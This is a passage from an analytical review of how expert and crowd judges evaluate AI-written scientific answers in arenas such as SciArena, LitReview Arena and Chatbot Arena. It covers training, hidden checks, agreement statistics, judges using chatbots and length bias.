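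Each SciArena recruit had a one-hour session with a team member before starting. The *MedFabric* judges had a call in which the researchers explained the task. LitReview Arena relied on a written guide that defined the five things to vote on and the four possible verdicts, with examples of good and bad drafts. It warned judges against being won over by fluent prose, treating a large number of citations as good coverage, or accepting generic remarks about future work as strong suggestions. Judges had to explain their votes in writing and could look up papers. Kim and colleagues gave their scientists written guidelines but no training or practice session, and invited them to write in with questions.

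Even specialists need shared rules for labelling, because two experts who agree on the facts can still choose different labels. Huang and colleagues set rules for sentences that are only partly right. A sentence is "supported" only if sources back every factual part of it, "inconclusive" if one part is impossible to confirm, and "contradictory" if a reliable source refutes one part and no equally strong source backs that part. Huang and colleagues therefore gave judges a short practice task on general topics, which tested the rules separately from the science. Arena votes raise similar questions, such as whether two equally weak answers are a tie or "both bad".

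It is harder to say whether training improves expert votes. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026) reports before-and-after figures from a project that labeled Russian social media posts for signs of suicide risk. Eight annotators first labeled 100 practice examples and discussed them with the team. During the first stage of the main work, a machine-learning specialist checked 30 of every 500 new labels and gave feedback. The average number of errors fell from five at the first check to two or three at later ones.

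The improvement is encouraging, but there was no comparison group without feedback, so the annotators might have improved through practice alone. They may also have learned to label posts the way the specialist did, which would make their labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. And labeling posts has little in common with comparing scientific answers.

SciArena and LitReview Arena can't show whether training improves experts' judgments either, because all their recruits received the training or the guide. A good test would randomly assign experts to a training session or a plain set of instructions, then have both groups vote on pairs in which one answer has a known flaw. If trained experts chose the sound answer more often, that would be stronger evidence that the hour of training was worthwhile than higher agreement alone.

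Instructions can also shape the preferences a study sets out to measure. LitReview Arena's judges read in their guide that more citations don't necessarily mean better coverage and that fluency can mislead. Zhao and colleagues later found that overall preferences followed structure and research suggestions more closely than coverage of the literature. The judges may well have held these views already, but the guide could account for some of the result. This matters more if the goal is to learn what researchers want when nobody has told them what to look for than if it is to find the best review by an agreed standard.

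### Trial rounds and hidden checks

A trial round tests how well candidates judge answers, which is harder to fake than a degree on a form. After filtering by degree, Sachdeva and colleagues gave candidates in each field ten questions, each with two answers, and asked them to evaluate the answers and mark everything wrong or problematic. The researchers then checked these evaluations for relevance, clarity and factual accuracy, and picked three people per field.

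A weakness of this method is that the organizers have to assess the candidates. A team of computer scientists can tell whether a historian's explanations are clear, but may not know whether they are correct. Articulate candidates could therefore have an advantage over knowledgeable ones, the same problem the project hopes to avoid when comparing AI answers.

A trial of ten pairs with known right answers measures a judge's accuracy only roughly. If the pass mark is eight, a judge who is right 60% of the time would still pass about one time in six, and a judge who is right 80% of the time would fail about one time in three. Written explanations help because they show why a judge chose an answer and whether a correct choice was luck.

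Trial rounds come before the main work, when candidates have every reason to be careful. To see how judges perform later, Huang and colleagues hid test claims with known answers among the real ones, making up a quarter of all items. Four out of five test claims were false, made by altering sentences from AI reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, inventing a reference or dropping an important qualification. Writing these false claims takes much less expertise than judging an unknown claim, because whoever makes the change knows that the result is wrong. The other test claims were narrow ones that the cited source clearly supported.

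The judges knew there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them. They worked in their own specialties, on reports they had chosen. Even so, they got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four-fifths of these claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80%. The judges must have accepted roughly between a quarter and a half of the false claims. The test items seem to have been sound, because when the researchers later revealed the items, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts.

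Credentials, close matching and financial incentives were therefore not enough to make these specialists reliable at catching errors on their own. Checking single claims differs from choosing the better of two answers, and a judge can miss several errors and still choose correctly. But the same kind of test would work for pairwise votes. Organizers could occasionally pair an answer with a deliberately damaged copy, much as Wu and Aji did with everyday questions, and see whether the judge prefers the original.

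In Huang and colleagues' trial rounds, judges concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as a session went on. Hidden items should therefore appear throughout a session, including near the end. The researchers also reduced the load by sampling the most important and error-prone claims from each report, because a report can contain hundreds of claims and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

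### Spotting abnormal voters

Public arenas can't interview every voter, so they look for unusual patterns. SciArena's check, which Zhao and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of AI models. Let a win for the first answer count as 1 and a win for the second as 0. For a new vote *Y*, the check calculates

$$p = \frac{(\text{earlier votes at least as high as } Y) + 1}{(\text{all earlier votes}) + 1}$$

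A small *p* means that few earlier voters made the same choice. Suppose Llama 4 Scout wrote the first answer and o3 the second, and 13 of 99 earlier voters preferred Llama. A new user who also prefers Llama gets *p* = 14/100 = 0.14. One who prefers o3 gets *p* = 1.

One unusual vote proves nothing, so the check adds up the evidence over a user's first *j* votes:

$$M_j = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

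In this example, each vote for Llama adds about 3.9 to the total and each vote for o3 adds nothing. At five randomly chosen points in the user's history, the check compares the total with a limit that ordinary voters would rarely reach. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, someone who voted for Llama every time would cross the limit at the ninth vote, when the total is 35.4 and the limit is 34.8.

This can catch a person who keeps voting for a weak model, perhaps to push it up the leaderboard. It is much less useful against other problems, and most volunteers cast too few votes for it to detect much. In Ai2's later count, the average SciArena user had cast only 2.3 votes. To exceed the limit after two votes, a user would have to side with fewer than about 4% of earlier voters both times. Even a preference for Llama 4 Scout over o3 isn't that rare.

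A user who votes at random would also nearly always pass. When two models are equally good, random votes look just like everyone else's. Even if every comparison were between o3 and Llama 4 Scout, a random voter's total would grow by about 2 per vote on average, slightly more slowly than the limit.

The formula is also one-sided. A vote for the second answer counts as 0, and no earlier vote can be lower, so *p* for that vote is always 1. Someone who always chose the second answer would never cross the limit unless SciArena's software also ran the test in the opposite direction.

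Most importantly, the check measures whether people vote like earlier voters, so a layperson who prefers longer answers will pass easily if others do too, while a specialist who keeps noticing an error everyone else has missed could look abnormal.

To check the quality of public votes, three SciArena authors reviewed 50 each. They didn't know enough about the topic to judge 17 of the 150. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. A 9% error rate would be quite good for an open website. But the votes came from across the sciences and weren't matched to the reviewers' expertise, so some that they found reasonable may have rewarded errors the reviewers also missed.

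### Judges who use AI

A judge can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The resulting vote is a single click that looks like any other. Most of the evidence on how often people use chatbots to do their work comes from writing tasks, because text gives more clues than a click.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written responses from online workers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen responses they believed came from AI. The most common clues were a typical AI writing style and suspiciously fast work. Thirty-one of the 44 had taken precautions, such as warnings or attention checks, so these measures don't stop everyone. Among researchers with more than five years of experience in this kind of work, 60% had noticed AI text. They may have run more studies, or be better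 at recognizing it.

These figures measure how many researchers noticed a problem, not how many workers used AI. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a separate study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered the survey said that they too had used AI to fill in parts of it, though the instructions didn't forbid it.

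Organizers can ask judges to explain their votes, then inspect the explanations. Sachdeva and colleagues read their experts' explanations, partly to check that AI hadn't written them. This check is far from certain to work, since a careful user can make AI text sound personal. Writing explanations is also tedious, which gives judges another reason to use a chatbot. A busy expert might compare the answers honestly and ask AI only to write up the reasons. An organizer who rejected that vote because the explanation sounded like AI would lose a good judgment.

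AI help can also change the judgment itself. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers on tasks where more than one label could be reasonable. Some workers saw labels suggested by an AI model. The suggestions didn't make them faster but made them more confident, and the workers followed the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. AI models scored higher when graded with these labels.

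Preference data could have the same problem. If judges copy their verdicts from a chatbot, a model judge will seem to agree well with human experts when it is partly agreeing with another AI model. Specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the experiment didn't test that.

Letting judges use AI openly may be worthwhile for factual questions. In later rounds, Huang and colleagues showed the same specialists an AI system's verdict on each claim and its reasons, then asked them to decide which case was stronger. Over several rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same claims repeatedly, but the AI systems' evidence probably helped a good deal. A project could let judges check facts with AI and ask them to make the final comparison themselves, though it could not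 reliably enforce that rule.

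## How reliable expert votes are

Experts who pass every check still disagree about which answer is better. Two expert votes on the same pair of scientific texts match about 55% to 85% of the time, depending on the study. Some of that range is due to the judges themselves, and much of the rest comes from how a study counts ties, how similar the texts are in quality, and what the judges have to decide.

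### SciArena's repeat votes

To test the votes of SciArena's recruited researchers, Zhao and colleagues randomly drew 100 questions from each of four disciplines, along with the two answers to each question. A second expert with a closely related background voted on all 400 pairs. Judges also voted again on pairs at least two weeks after first judging them.

| Discipline | Agreement, two experts | Agreement, same expert later | Weighted kappa, two experts | Weighted kappa, same expert later |
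|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Natural science | 82% | 94% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 96% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| All four | 82% | 94% | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The published vote counts make it possible to work out kappa by hand. Of SciArena's 20,832 votes, 43.7% went to the first answer, 45.1% to the second, 8.4% were ties and 2.8% were "both bad". Two people voting at random in those proportions would match with probability

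$$p_e = 0.437^2 + 0.451^2 + 0.084^2 + 0.028^2 \approx 0.40$$

which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.70$$

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.76 is higher because a weighted kappa counts some disagreements as smaller than others:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{weighted disagreement observed}}{\text{weighted disagreement expected by chance}}$$

They don't state the weights they used for kappa. A natural choice would be to count opposite winners as a full disagreement, and a winner against a tie or "both bad" as half of one. Chance would then produce a weighted disagreement of about 0.49, so a kappa of 0.76 means that the experts' weighted disagreement was about 0.12. Since 18% of the votes differed, the experts picked opposite winners in about 6% of pairs, and in the other 12% one expert picked a winner and the other didn't. If the real weights were similar, the experts seldom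 reversed each other, which is more reassuring than the 82% agreement rate suggests. But a weighted kappa needs the options in order, and it is less clear where "both bad" belongs than a tie, which clearly goes between the two answers.

The second expert also had a harder job, because they had to guess what the first had hoped to learn by asking the question. Some of the 18% may therefore be about what the asker wanted rather than which answer was better.

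Experts agreed with their own earlier votes 94% of the time, but with each other only 82% of the time. If slips were the only reason for disagreement, the two rates would be about the same, so the gap suggests that most disagreements come from lasting differences between experts. The 94% may be too high because people remembered some of their earlier choices, though with about 130 votes each they probably forgot many.

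Experts in the humanities and social sciences agreed least with each other and most with themselves. This may be because scholars in these fields hold firm but differing views of what makes a good answer. But each discipline had only 100 pairs, so each figure for agreement between experts could be off by about seven points either way, and the differences between disciplines may be due to chance.

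### Authors as auditors

Three SciArena authors rated a sample of its public votes as reasonable, debatable or wrong. Of the votes they could judge, they called 9% wrong. This figure can't be compared directly with the 18% disagreement among recruited experts to show that the public votes better, because the SciArena test is easier to pass. Its raters only had to decide whether someone else's choice was acceptable, whereas the second experts had to choose a winner themselves.

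Zhao and colleagues also had a stake in the result, because they use the audit to argue that public votes are reliable. This could have biased the audit without any dishonesty. Many votes fall near the line between "debatable" and "wrong", and a person who hopes the data are good will tend to be generous. They don't mention hiding the original vote from the auditors, and people can easily find reasons for a verdict they have already seen.

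The auditors counted a vote as wrong if most reviewers would probably disagree with it, so they had to predict a majority opinion. A specialist who rejected an answer because of an error that few people know about could therefore count as wrong. Only one author checked each vote, so nobody knows how often the auditors would have agreed.

The authors judged 12 of 133 votes wrong, but given sampling error, the true rate could be about 5% to 15%. If the 17 other votes, which they couldn't judge, were also wrong, the rate in the sample would be 19%. A stronger audit would have outside specialists vote on the same pairs without seeing the original votes, and would mix in pairs judged by the recruited researchers for comparison.

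### Agreement question by question

In LitReview Arena, Zhao and colleagues collected five separate votes that, unlike a single overall vote, can reveal which parts of the judgment experts agree on. They measured how often two experts gave the same verdict on each question, and how often two AI models acting as judges did.

| Question | Two experts | Two AI judges | AI judge and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
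| Coverage of the literature | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.586 |
| Support for claims | 0.556 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| Structure | 0.639 | 0.747 | 0.598 |
| Research suggestions | 0.556 | 0.739 | 0.620 |
| Overall utility | 0.861 | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Experts agreed well on overall utility and coverage, but only slightly more than half the time on claim support and research suggestions. If they used the four options in the same proportions as SciArena's voters, kappa would be about 0.77 for overall utility and 0.26 for the two questions with the least agreement.

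The paper's text describes these results more favorably than its table does. It states that expert agreement is "consistently higher than judge agreement" on structure and research suggestions, but in the table the experts agreed with each other less often than the two AI judges did on both. "Judge agreement" may instead mean how often an AI judge matched an expert, in which case the statement is true for structure (64% against 60%) but still false for research suggestions (56% against 62%). The text also takes the 86% agreement on overall utility as a sign that noise doesn't dominate the experts' verdicts. That is a fair conclusion about overall utility, but not about claim support or research suggestions.

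The paper doesn't give the number of pairs that two experts both judged, but all five agreement figures are multiples of 1/36 (0.861 is 31/36 and 0.556 is 20/36), so there may have been only 36. In that case, the true agreement rate could be from about 71% to 94% for overall utility and from about 40% to 70% for claim support. The difference of 11 pairs between the two is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

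Experts can agree on which draft is better overall while disagreeing about its parts, perhaps because some pairs were lopsided. In the arena, drafts written by people won 77% of their decisive matches against AI drafts, and two judges can easily agree that one draft is much more useful without agreeing on why. Coverage is also fairly easy to see in a reference list. To judge claim support, an expert has to open cited papers, and two experts who each check a few claims will often check different ones. Low agreement on claim support may therefore come more from incomplete checking than from differences of opinion.

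### Why some panels agree less

Xu and colleagues had experts compare answers to Reddit questions, either two written by people or one written by a person and one by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Experts who judged the same pair agreed 80% of the time. They had to pick a winner, so this figure isn't directly comparable with SciArena's 82%. With only two options, chance agreement is about 50%, and 80% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60.

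Only four of the seven fields had more than one expert. Agreement between experts, measured by kappa, was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics, based on 20 questions each. Chemistry, law and computing had one expert each, so it is impossible to separate that person's taste from the quality of the answers. In law, for example, the only expert judged ten questions and preferred GPT-3's answers 90% of the time. Agreement was higher when people had written both answers.

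*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Allen Institute for AI, found expert agreement at the low end of the range. The institute hired five judges, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 computer science questions, two of the judges ranked three long AI-written reports, with ties allowed. They agreed on only 55.0% of the resulting pairs of reports, even though each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes.

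This is partly because the pair counted as a full disagreement when one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but this can't be right as described. If 45% of pairs are disagreements, giving all of them half credit would raise agreement to only 77.5%. The 82.9% would make sense if those cases got full credit. The judges would then have chosen opposite winners for about 17% of pairs.

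Hwang and colleagues compared six systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement rose substantially when they kept only three that clearly differed. SciArena drew its pairs from 47 models with a wide range of scores, so many of its comparisons were probably easier. High agreement can therefore reflect easy pairs as much as good judges, and the same experts will agree less as AI models become more alike in quality.

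Disagreement between experts can exceed the difference a study is meant to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study of AI-written lung cancer analyses, two experts' quality ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two versions of the AI agents being compared were only 0.39 points apart.

Agreement was also low when experts compared research ideas. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists on pairs of AI-written research proposals. Two or more experts judged 3,888 of the pairs, and they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. They agreed least on feasibility, at 53.8%. In small trials, average agreement was 54% among four biologists and 56% among four physicists.

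Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality. Alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of judges, and 0.61 would normally suggest fairly good agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the raw agreement of 57%. About 44% of votes went to one side, 45% to the other and 11% to neither. Given those shares, correcting 57% for chance agreement yields about 0.27, and even a formula that is lenient about ties would give roughly 0.4 at most. The raw agreement is therefore the safer figure.

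Weaker judges probably don't explain the low agreement. Ideation Arena and LitReview Arena share eight authors, both had 105 judges, and the numbers of judges in most research areas are almost identical, so the two panels were probably much the same people. Judges agreed on 86% of literature reviews and 57% of research ideas. A literature review describes existing work, which a judge can look up. Ideation Arena told experts not to consult outside papers and asked which idea they would rather invest time and resources in, so their votes were partly predictions about research that nobody had done.

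### Carelessness, ambiguity and differences of opinion

Agreement figures don't distinguish between different causes of disagreement. A careless judge may skim an answer or click the wrong button. Two careful judges may interpret an ambiguous question differently. Two experts may also understand the question in the same way, read both answers closely and still prefer different ones. Collecting more votes averages out careless mistakes, but an ambiguous question needs to be reworded. If the experts really differ in opinion, the average mainly reflects who was on the panel.

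Repeat votes are the most direct evidence on carelessness, and on SciArena they changed only 6% of the time. Scores seem to be less stable. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, scored AI-written business proposals and scored some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The exact figure means little, because it could come from as few as eight scores. It is still plausible that scores are less stable than votes, because a judge who has become stricter may take a point off both answers and still prefer the same one.

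Ambiguity in a question is easy to overlook until two people answer it differently. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, asked experts to check claims such as the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. Alpha for the whole task was only 0.39, and senior experts had to settle the disputed labels. The polysemy question on SciArena is also ambiguous, because it asked for "statistical models". A judge who took this to mean equations might reject both answers, while one who would accept a description of a growth curve could choose either.

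Vague criteria have a similar effect. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, experts answered multiple-choice questions about papers on microbes and cancer. They completely disagreed in only 26 of 336 cases. All 26 concerned whether the sample was large enough, whether the results applied to African populations, or whether the evidence met certain criteria for a microbe causing cancer. When the experts gave graded ratings, they completely disagreed in 19 of 96 cases. Clearer rules might settle some of these disputes, though scientists also disagree about how large a sample should be.

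An example from LitReview Arena shows how a difference of scientific opinion can decide a vote. An expert compared two drafts reviewing the brain's dopamine system. The losing draft emphasized reward prediction error, the idea that dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward. The expert marked it down on coverage for not explaining that the field has no unified account of what dopamine circuits do. A neuroscientist who considers reward prediction error the best general account available might have preferred that draft, and judging more carefully would not make the two agree.

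Experts who agree on the facts may still weigh them differently. In another example, an expert compared two drafts on ways to measure how well AI analyzes medical images. The expert found one broader and better supported and the other better organized. The expert chose the broader one overall, but someone who wanted an overview of the field could reasonably have chosen the other. Hwang and colleagues found that one judge's overall rankings mostly followed that judge's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another judge gave much more weight to whether citations backed the claims.

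Greater expertise doesn't necessarily resolve these differences. Hwang and colleagues asked judges to reconsider cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them about whether part of a report was relevant. On topics close to their specialty, judges often switched to the AI's verdict. On questions they had written about their own research, they switched less often and more often said both verdicts were defensible.

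Experts may also be unable to state the standards they apply. Lin and colleagues adjusted an AI model to predict each expert's scores, using example scores and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own account of their criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. But the model was small and may have made poor use of the extra text, and the experts described their criteria after scoring, so some descriptions may have been rationalizations.

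Peer review has the same difficulty, even though experts have far more time and follow a formal process. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Both times, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of the papers the other accepted. The experts agreed more often than chance would predict, but a paper's acceptance still depended partly on which committee reviewed it.

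Organizers could find out why two experts disagree by showing them each other's reasons and letting them vote again. The second vote should correct careless mistakes, and the explanations should reveal whether the question was ambiguous. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be a real difference of opinion. The experts would need to vote independently first, so that neither defers to the other.

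### Agreement without accuracy

Experts can agree often and still be wrong. Suppose two judges choose between a sound answer and a flawed one, and each independently picks the sound answer 90% of the time. They will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, the same rate as SciArena's experts. They would also agree in 82% of cases if each picked the sound answer only 10% of the time. Experts are unlikely to be that inaccurate in general, but they could be on a particular type of error, such as a plausible claim that the cited paper doesn't support, or an omission that makes an answer unsafe to follow.

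Judges can agree with each other often and still judge quality poorly, as the two AI judges on LitReview Arena did. They agreed on overall utility 75% of the time, but the one compared with the experts matched them only 61% of the time. That model also ranked the human-written drafts eighth out of ten, while experts ranked them first. Zhao and colleagues attribute the agreement between the models to shared preferences, perhaps for fluent, polished text.

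Some of the agreement between experts could come from a shared liking for detail rather than shared expertise. In Xu and colleagues' data, always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts' choices 68% of the time. Two people who each favored the longer answer that often, and had nothing else in common, would agree in about 56% of cases, so length can't explain most of the experts' 80% agreement. Longer answers may also have often deserved to win.

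Experts can also agree on most items but agree poorly on which ones are wrong. For 27 of the papers in their study, Kim and colleagues had two scientists judge the same 908 criticisms from human and AI reviewers. The scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because both found most of the criticisms correct. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this imbalance and was 0.82.

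Both statistics are legitimate, but kappa better reflects how little the two scientists agreed on which criticisms to reject. If they rejected criticisms equally often, the published figures imply that each rejected about 11%, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other did so only about a third of the time. Most of their agreement was on criticisms they both accepted as good. A judge looking for the flaw in an AI answer has the harder task of recognizing what is wrong.

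Stable rankings, like high agreement, don't rule out a bias that most judges share. Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random half of Ideation Arena's judges and recalculated the leaderboard. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original, even though two experts agreed on an idea only 57% of the time, because individual differences largely cancel out over thousands of votes. Shared preferences remain, and one of them may be for longer proposals. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.84, a bigger change than losing half the experts caused. Longer proposals may simply have been better worked out, however, so the drop doesn't prove that the judges favored length itself.

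## Whether experts and crowds prefer different answers

Experts often disagree with each other, so a crowd voter would often disagree with an expert even if both groups judged equally well. The useful test is whether a crowd voter and an expert disagree more often than two experts do. Several arenas have tried this by asking experts to judge pairs of answers that crowd voters had already judged.

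### Experts judge the crowd's pairs

LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, randomly sampled 160 comparisons for its 2024 paper on the site. Each compared an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, with one from Meta's Llama-2-13B or OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, judged the same answers without seeing the models' names. They were told to check facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

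Researchers ran similar checks on two other arenas. For *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) had three PhD students judge 100 of the visitors' comparisons from a part of the same website where visitors ask questions about images. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a site where visitors ask for computer programs, run both results and vote. Two programmers with more than five years of experience judged 470 of those sessions again, running all the code themselves.

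| Site | Crowd voter and expert agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| VisionArena, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| VisionArena, with ties | 56% | 59% |
| BigCodeArena | 80% and 86% | 83% |

Where a cell has two figures, there is one for each expert. On Chatbot Arena, visitors agreed with an expert 77% of the time on average, and two experts agreed with each other 85% of the time. On VisionArena, the gap between these two rates was five points excluding ties and three points including them, small enough to be chance in a sample of 100. On BigCodeArena, visitors agreed with the two programmers 83.2% of the time on average, as often as the programmers agreed with each other.

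Some of the gap on Chatbot Arena probably comes from factual errors that visitors overlooked, and LMSYS attributes most of the gap to such errors. Only the experts had instructions to check facts. But both experts also had to guess what the visitors wanted, so they could agree with each other and still misread the request. The visitor would then seem to be mistaken despite being the best judge of the three.

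Miroyan and colleagues stress this point about Search Arena, where answers cite web pages. Three experts checked 100 of its votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the visitor 68% of the time. This is the lowest of the comparable figures, from the site whose answers most resemble scientific ones. With only 100 votes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 77%, and the figure alone doesn't establish whether visitors voted carelessly or the questions were hard to judge for someone who hadn't asked them.

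### Who the experts and the crowds were

None of these checks used questions about the scientific literature. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask about subjects as different as poetry and travel, and LMSYS sorted their questions into 600 topics, none of which made up more than about 1% of the total. The Berkeley students could not have been specialists in most of these topics. They were experts in the sense that they were well educated and took the time to look things up, much like the master's graduates in Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors. Chou and colleagues don't describe their PhD students as specialists in the subjects of the images either. Only BigCodeArena's programmers clearly knew the subject they were judging.

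The crowds were not typical of the public. LMSYS expected its visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, and Chou and colleagues thought most of theirs worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk might have agreed much less with the experts.

BigCodeArena's crowd included experts. Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source programming communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise. They asked these volunteers to hold conversations of at least two exchanges, then dropped shorter conversations from the data and drew the 470 test sessions from the rest. The volunteers may therefore have cast a large share of the votes that the two programmers checked, in which case the 83% partly measures how well programmers agree with each other.

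Non-experts can also judge programs more easily than prose about research, such as a literature review, because they can test a program by running it. A visitor to BigCodeArena can click through two web pages and see that one doesn't work.

### Agreement is easy when one model is much better

The Chatbot Arena figures have another weakness, because GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents. These are the shares of comparisons it won:

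| Opponent | Visitors | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 83% | 89% |

The visitors, who read the answers, matched the first expert 73% of the time, less often than a voter who always picked GPT-4 Turbo's answer over Llama's without reading either would have. That voter would have matched the expert 89% of the time if the expert never called a tie. If ties counted as half a win, the match would still be at least 79%, because the expert must have chosen GPT-4 Turbo outright in at least that share of comparisons.

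Real voters couldn't have used this strategy because they didn't know which model was which. But the calculation shows that an agreement rate of 73% is weak evidence here, since visitors could reach it with almost no idea when Llama had given the better answer. VisionArena's check is more informative in this respect because its experts judged answers from many different pairs of models.

### From single votes to rankings

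The visitors and experts disagreed on roughly a quarter of Chatbot Arena's comparisons, but their win rates for GPT-4 Turbo differed by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Many of the disagreements must have canceled out, because only the visitor preferred the weaker model in some comparisons and only the expert did in others. Both groups therefore put GPT-4 Turbo first, but its lead over Llama on the Elo scale would be larger by the experts' votes (330 to 370 points) than by the visitors' (about 250).

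A simple model shows why canceling works. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in a share *p* of comparisons, and each crowd vote is the expert's verdict with a chance *e* of being reversed at random. The crowd then prefers A in a share

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *e* is below one half, *q* is on the same side of 50% as *p*. Random mistakes shrink the gap between two models but don't change which one is ahead, if there are enough votes to detect the smaller gap.

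Mistakes that favor one model behave differently. Suppose that B always writes the longer answer, that 70% of crowd voters judge exactly as experts do, and that the other 30% simply choose the longer answer. If experts prefer A 60% of the time, the results are:

| Voters | Agreement with experts | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | n/a | 60% |
| Crowd that reverses a quarter of verdicts at random | 75% | 55% |
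| Crowd in which 30% always choose the longer answer | 82% | 42% |

The second crowd agrees with the experts more often than the first but still gets the ranking wrong. Collecting more votes would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A high rate of agreement on single votes therefore doesn't show that a crowd will rank models as experts would. Wu and Aji's planted-error experiment shows that this can happen in practice, since its crowd ranked long answers with major errors above short correct ones.

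Chou and colleagues ranked models using 516 verdicts from four PhD students and compared the result with the ranking from visitors' votes. The verdicts covered five comparisons for each pair of models where possible. The models' scores from the two groups correlated at 0.88, and their rank orders at 0.87. With the 17 models in VisionArena's voting data, a rank correlation of 0.87 means a model's place typically differed by two or three positions between the rankings.

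Some of those differences must be noise, because each model appeared in only about 60 of the students' comparisons, leaving its score uncertain by around 90 Elo points either way. The two groups' underlying preferences could therefore correlate more strongly than 0.88. But a correlation across 17 models can be high even if the crowd badly overrates one of them.

In VisionArena, InternVL2 ranked highest among the models whose weights anyone can download, and Chou and colleagues attribute this largely to its style of answering rather than its ability. It did especially well when people asked for a description of an image. Length also influenced votes most on these requests, with a style coefficient of 0.46, compared with 0.19 for homework questions. In Elo terms, an answer one standardized unit longer gained about 80 points on descriptions and 33 on homework. The PhD students may have liked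 long descriptions too, in which case comparing their ranking with the visitors' would not reveal the effect of length.

### When presentation sways experts

Experts' rankings can also depend on presentation. Hwang and colleagues had five judges rank long AI-written reports on computer science, and compared their preferences with scores from an AI model that grades each report's coverage, relevance and citations. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.40 for the average scores of the six systems that wrote the reports, but only 0.25 for individual reports. As on Chatbot Arena, judges who disagree considerably on single items can agree more on averages.

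One system, Elicit, accounted for much of the remaining mismatch. When Hwang and colleagues left it out, tau for the system averages rose from 0.40 to 0.70. The experts tended to rank Elicit's reports lower than the automatic scores did. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to a common format so that appearance would not favor any system, and they suspect that this spoiled the intended look of Elicit's reports. If they are right, highly educated judges ranked a system several places lower because its layout had changed. With only six systems, however, removing any one of them could change tau a lot.

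### Style on SciArena and Search Arena

The evidence on whether experts and crowds prefer different answers to scientific questions is indirect. Zhao and colleagues calculated how strongly surface features influenced votes on SciArena, where most of the early voters were published graduate students, and compared the results with those from Search Arena, which is open to everyone.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
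|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

An answer with one standardized unit more citations than its rival would win 55% of votes on Search Arena but only about 51% on SciArena. In the last row, SciArena's voters marked down irrelevant citations, which Search Arena's visitors had favored. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and more reliable votes.

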